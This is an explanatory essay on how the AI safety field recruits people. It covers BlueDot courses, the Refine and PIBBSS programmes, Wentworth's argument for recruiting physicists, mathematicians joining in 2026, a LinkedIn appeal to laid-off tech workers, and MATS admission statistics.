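Anyone who says that capable people are missing from AI safety assumes that somebody can recognise them. When LessWrong users described impressive friends, they mentioned olympiads, perfect grades and difficult degrees. Rose relied on recommendations from advisers already in the field. Both methods find people who resemble those already there.

Among the AI researchers interviewed for Gates's study, those who thought the argument invalid had a lower average h-index, a measure that combines how many papers someone has written with how often others cite them. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept the argument. The second correlation, based on 67 people, explains only about 14% of the variation in rankings, and Gates compared so many pairs of variables that some would look connected by chance. Still, these results are hard to reconcile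 with the idea, which critics sometimes imply, that only second-rate researchers take the danger seriously.

The most-cited researchers may not be the best at alignment. In a LessWrong discussion, one user argued that most highly successful scientists excel at solving problems others have already defined clearly, while much of alignment work is still working out what the problems are. If so, a good publication record may reflect the wrong skill. Others thought parts of the field had become well defined enough for any competent machine learning researcher to help.

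Gates planned to approach more specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them, and fewer in computer vision, partly because the reinforcement learning specialists had been more sympathetic. That is a sensible use of limited time, but if every recruiter did the same, the field would fill up with people from reinforcement learning. People would come to see that as the natural background for the work and computer vision researchers as unsuited to it, mainly because recruiters had approached so few of them.

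Aaronson's field, computational complexity, seems relevant to alignment largely because Christiano brought its ideas into alignment research. Christiano had been Aaronson's student at MIT and did a doctorate in quantum computing before turning to AI safety full-time. If an economist or a biologist had been equally influential early on, OpenAI might have written to a professor in that field instead of Aaronson.

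A fairer test would be to bring in people with unusual backgrounds and see how well they do. The field's own members would judge most of the results, so they might still favour work that looks like theirs. Their preferences would matter less for problems with a definite answer, such as finding a fault that another team has hidden in a model. A newcomer who finds the fault has succeeded, whatever anyone thinks of their training.

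## Recruiting beyond the usual routes

Recruiters who look for people like themselves may pass on their own mistakes. Partly for this reason, several organisations have tried to recruit people who had never read LessWrong or joined an effective altruism group. Some opened courses to anyone interested, while others looked for physicists, philosophers, mathematicians or people with long careers in government and business.

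### Shared reading and shared mistakes

One writer on the EA Forum complained that people in AI safety often thought outsiders weren't worth talking to until they had absorbed all of *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's writing. People understandably tire of explaining why no one could simply unplug a dangerous AI. But required reading makes a field more uniform, and people who learned a subject from the same few texts are more likely to make the same mistakes.

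Suppose a safety plan has a flaw, and each of ten reviewers has an even chance of missing it. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they would all miss it for the same reason, such as an assumption they took from the same book, the chance could be as high as one in two.

Most sciences expect newcomers to learn the standard texts, and few biologists would listen to a colleague who relied on Lamarck. The writer answered that AI safety is young and has few tested results for newcomers to ignore. Others replied that the field was already more varied than the writer had implied, because many leading researchers, including Russell and Christiano, knew the classic arguments and accepted only parts of them. The safety researcher who had started before reading *Superintelligence* said he had brought a feel for how small errors affect numerical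 methods. He had also learned a great deal from Christiano from the start, so he was not an outsider for long.

People in the field share funders and friends as well as reading. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in late 2025 that Coefficient had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and work with one another. As a result, a few ideas can attract most of the effort. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this happened with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blames Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject stay away from academic conferences and reinvent existing methods.

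A close community works faster than academic publishing. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in leading AI research is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. If the field had waited for academic approval, it would have started much later.

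This explains why the community became so close, but it is a weaker reason to stay that way now that universities are interested. People who trust each other can spread mistakes as quickly as discoveries. They also need outsiders to believe them, and Transformer points out that the public trusts scientists partly because of slow practices such as peer review.

University laboratories could supply some of the missing scrutiny, since they have more freedom than companies to choose their topics. But the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the best models. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so universities, too, get some of their money for it from Coefficient Giving, which makes them less independent of the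 existing field than they look.

### Courses open to anyone

The largest effort to widen the field is BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, with live discussions in small groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken the courses. The organisation has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

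On its *Technical AI Safety* course page, BlueDot Impact calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field" and says that hundreds of former students work in the field. The courses, listed as AI Safety Fundamentals, ranked third among the sources of MATS applicants. They are therefore an important way in, but the claim that they are the main one is hard to check.

The best evidence is a follow-up of the 342 people accepted onto the 2022 alignment course. Staff judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when they applied, and that 123 were doing so about two years later. Of the additional 105 people, 85 had wanted to enter the field from the start, so the course probably helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and staff thought most of them would not be in the field without the course.

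The course cost £440 a student, or about £7,500 for each of those 20. The course was cheap even if the true number was half as large. But the staff were assessing their own work, mostly from people's online profiles and a survey. AI also became much more prominent in those two years, so some of the 20 might have become interested anyway.

Hundreds of BlueDot's 10,000 students work on AI safety. If later students had entered the field at the same rate as those of 2022, the number would be about 3,600. Many later students have had less time to find a job. A larger course also attracts more people who are only curious and so less likely to change careers.

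A course can recruit new people while still teaching existing ideas. Richard Ngo, a well-known AI researcher, designed the 2022 curriculum, and the organiser of another programme thought the curriculum strongly reflected his own view of the problem.

### Researchers from other disciplines

That organiser ran Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture, an AI company in London. He wanted people who would develop entirely new approaches. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that programmes such as MATS could not easily produce such people, because newcomers who learn from established researchers also learn to see the problem as those researchers do. Refine therefore used a general mentor who would question participants' ideas without steering participants towards a particular research agenda.

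Refine took five people in August 2022, none of them British or American. Two were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. By the end, two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still working out an approach, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the organiser gave the programme 0 out of 5 on its original aim.

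He partly blamed the advertising. He had announced Refine on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, which drew people who were alike in many ways. He said there was "no way" he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. The preparatory reading, five posts by established alignment researchers, may not have helped either. All the participants said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. But the organiser came to doubt that training people to find new approaches was the best use of his time, and planned no second round.

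PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has lasted longer. Since 2022 the fellowship has paired researchers from other fields, usually with a doctorate or close to one, with mentors in AI safety. Its review of the 2024 programme in London lists 12 fellows. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and found that some of the features researchers identify inside AI models tend to occur together, although a common method treats them as independent. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on a theory of how models learn, and the organisers think he might not have moved into AI safety without the fellowship. Shaun Raviv, a journalist, used the fellowship to prepare to write about the subject.

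Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them at least 7 out of 10. The organisers noted that the fellows were more senior than the year before and worked more on present-day AI systems, but wanted a better balance of research directions in future. These aims conflict, because a biologist who adopts AI researchers' methods will find it easier to publish and get a job but is less likely to notice something those researchers have all missed.

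Few people are recruited this way. PIBBSS had just over 73 alumni from all its previous rounds when it advertised a cohort of about 20 for Cape Town, starting in November 2026. It invited ecologists, linguists and media scholars, among others, to apply. Conjecture's organiser had noticed that even PIBBSS struggled to recruit from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

### Wentworth's physicists

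John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field has recruited the wrong people. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of its members to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice takes on a very hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, gets modest results and keeps his funding. Wentworth argues that the field gradually fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

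Wentworth puts much of the blame on university effective altruism clubs, which he considers the main source of new alignment researchers. He says they attract fairly ordinary science students, who lack the skills to find a way into the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and have them form a community mostly separate from the present one. A physics degree isn't essential, and Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate one.

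Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that this account of where people come from seemed "quite wrong". He cited the small share of undergraduates among MATS fellows, which does not address Wentworth's other charge, that researchers avoid the hardest problems.

As evidence for recruiting physicists, Wentworth says that those he has met, for example at the alignment theory conference ILIAD, quickly saw ways to make progress. But anyone who attends such a conference is already interested. A LessWrong user who raised the subject with ordinary physicists found little interest. Someone involved in ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, predicted that few skilled physicists would want to do the work and that those few would not do it well. In this person's experience, raw intelligence had little to do with the quality of people's later work.

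Reviewers returned to the essay a year later and still disagreed. One found Wentworth's description of people flinching from hard problems insightful. Another thought much of what he mocked was sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Neither Wentworth nor his critics compared the work of physicists with that of other newcomers, which would be the obvious way to settle the disagreement.

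### Mathematicians in 2026

Many mathematicians started paying attention to AI in 2026 without being recruited, because it had become so good at their work. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes their reaction as "grief, anger, and a desperate search for fresh ideas".

The most prominent mathematician to move into AI safety is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, often considered the highest honour in mathematics, and told reporters the same day that he would soon join OpenAI's safety team. In May he had helped to check an OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had once tried the same idea and given up because it took too long, as Huxiu reported in *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026). He has stopped taking doctoral students because the profession may not survive, and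 is compiling advice for mathematicians who want to work on AI. Nichols reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place for him to work on it is inside an AI company.

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post from the same summer, a mathematician says that leading researchers are going to OpenAI without having considered the danger "for five minutes". The mathematician would be happy to talk some of them out of going, and regards recruiting them to alignment as a bonus.

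The writer had persuaded about 20 friends and colleagues, through conversation, that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. The same explanations had drawn only incredulous stares a year earlier. The writer thought these conversations worked because the people already trusted each other, and was reluctant to try them with near strangers. Recommending Yudkowsky and Soares's book seldom worked without a long introduction, but recommending Alexander's review of it worked better.

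Others are trying to give mathematicians problems to work on. One commenter had just opened Math for AI Safety, an online collection with more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated. Sceptics answered that many alignment problems are still too vague for mathematics, or too hard to make progress on. PrincInt, the new name of the organisation behind PIBBSS, advertised research posts in Canada on the mathematics of understanding AI models, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

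A mathematician who is ready to switch may still not find a place. One who was leaving a university post in mathematical physics wrote that the learning theory team at Resolution, a new research organisation, had stopped accepting applications because it had too many to process.

### An appeal to laid-off workers

On 22 May 2026 a former Google employee who organises effective altruism activities in San Francisco posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, urging people who had lost technology jobs to consider AI safety. Within 24 hours, 27 people had booked a call. The organiser then replaced the booking calendar with a form, which 13 people filled in. A small grant from BlueDot paid to run the post as an advert for 12 days.

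By 2 June the LinkedIn post had appeared on screens 118,000 times, according to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, the organiser's account. The guide had about 2,200 views, and 105 people had saved the post. Only about 11 of the 27 calls had taken place, and one caller could not remember why they had arranged to talk. Some people had cancelled or not turned up, and other calls were still to come.

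Many calls turned into introductions to the field, though the organiser had expected callers who had read a book such as *Superintelligence* or watched a video, accepted the argument and wanted to know what to do next. Several callers had worked in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with abuse and harmful content, and assumed AI safety was the same kind of work. One described it as stopping users from abusing AI and stopping AI from producing material that breaks the rules. Another example was an AI-made advert that accidentally included something like a satanic symbol and drew people towards a cult. A father had read about a teenager's suicide and wanted to know how companies could catch such harms earlier.

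Like many of the academics Hobbhahn met, these callers had a reasonable idea of AI safety, but it differed from the one behind the appeal. The organiser found it hard to convince people of the more distant and extreme dangers unless they already shared effective altruism's concern for the long-run future, although parents and people who had read about AI on their own could sometimes be convinced without it.

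The calls also showed that a list of links is of little use to a beginner. While taking a software engineer through the guide, the organiser realised that it contained far too much for someone new to the field. Filtering the 80,000 Hours job board by seniority did not make the board much easier for an experienced product manager to use.

The organiser chose five callers to stay in touch with, two of them for monthly coaching. By July, one mid-career programme manager had won a place on a security residency in Las Vegas, a candidate for an operations job had reached the late interviews, and about five people had applied to BlueDot because of the post. The organiser did not yet know of anyone who had got a job through it. These are still reasonable results for one person's spare time and a small grant, and they came much more from conversations with a few people than from the 118,000 appearances.

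### Experienced professionals

Mid-career professionals can find the field hard to enter even when they understand it. Interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had been trying to move into AI safety, and to seven people who run organisations in the field or help them hire. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. One had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

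Five of those on the hiring side described screening questions that tested how well applicants knew the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Someone with 20 years in a ministry may do badly on these questions even if they would do the job well. A public health specialist who had worked mostly in government recalled being told several times that former officials were too rigid for AI safety, although public health workers constantly have to make decisions quickly with poor information.

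Employers had reasons to be careful. One received 670 applications for a single post. Some applicants, apparently using AI, had tailored their CVs so closely to the advert that they could not discuss the experience they had listed. Others had impressive records but did poorly when given real tasks. Still, hiring managers saw many strong candidates, at least 20 in each round in one case. The organisations left some posts empty for months even though they think they may have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe.

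Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same difficulties. Those who found work quickly had less reason to reply, so the interviews probably overrepresent people with a bad experience.

### Too many applicants and too few

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 applications and made 126 offers, or 5.7%. Competition this strong raises the question of whether the field needs more applicants.

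Employers nevertheless say they can't find the people they want. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people running leading organisations in the field for *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. The shortage of Mandarin speakers fits with 80,000 Hours' wish to reach more Chinese students.

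A field can have many applicants per vacancy and still be unable to fill some posts. Suppose it has 100 vacancies. Eighty are for machine learning researchers, and 2,000 people apply for them. The other 20 are for people who understand both AI and Chinese politics, and eight apply. The field has about 20 applicants for every vacancy, but at least 12 posts stay empty. Recruiting another 1,000 machine learning graduates would not fill any of them.

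Plenty of people want to work on AI policy, but few of them have done policy work before. At MATS, 445 applicants chose policy and strategy as one of their interests, and 17 of them (3.8%) received offers, compared with 107 of 1,683 (6.4%) for experimental research. Barnes reports that one to three years of policy experience is usually enough. Several employers said that, except in technical research, a talented person with that much relevant experience could learn what they need to know about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. If so, teaching officials about AI would ease the shortage of experienced candidates sooner than waiting for AI enthusiasts to gain policy experience.

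MATS also has plenty of people willing to mentor. It accepted everyone who offered for summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. The number of places must depend more on money, and on how many mentors meet its standards, than on how many volunteer.

A large surplus of applicants would matter less if programmes could reliably identify the best ones. In an analysis of several rounds, MATS (2026) concluded that information in the applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. If this held for all 2,200 applicants, only about a quarter of the 126 who would have done best would be among the 126 chosen. The true share is probably higher, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, and differences are harder to predict among people who have already passed the same tests.

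On the same assumption, the average fellow would perform like someone at the 84th percentile of applicants. If MATS attracted twice as many similar applicants for the same number of places, this would rise only to about the 87th percentile, and another 2,200 people would have spent time on unsuccessful applications. A few applicants with rare skills could add much more.

The selection process can also screen out some of the outsiders whom recruitment reaches. On the experimental track, research skill makes up half of an applicant's main score, and MATS reduces that part by 40% if the person's experience is remote from the projects on offer. A biologist with 9 out of 10 for research would drop to 5.4, below a machine learning graduate with 6. This is sensible if fellows have to produce results within months, but it disadvantages the people most likely to bring in a different way of thinking.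 Applicants from outside the field are also unlikely to have a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation. These references were the kind most closely linked to selection, although they predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly.

People also disagree about whether newcomers recruited through a wider search need to accept the argument about extinction. Someone who hires for Lightcone felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about it. Kidd said that MATS mentors increasingly look for skill in running experiments, which he saw as an improvement. Both could be right about different jobs. A good engineer can test a safeguard without believing that AI will kill anyone, but a person choosing which safeguards to build needs to know what they are for. The organiser of the LinkedIn appeal similarly thought that conviction mattered most in research, then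 in policy, and least in operations.
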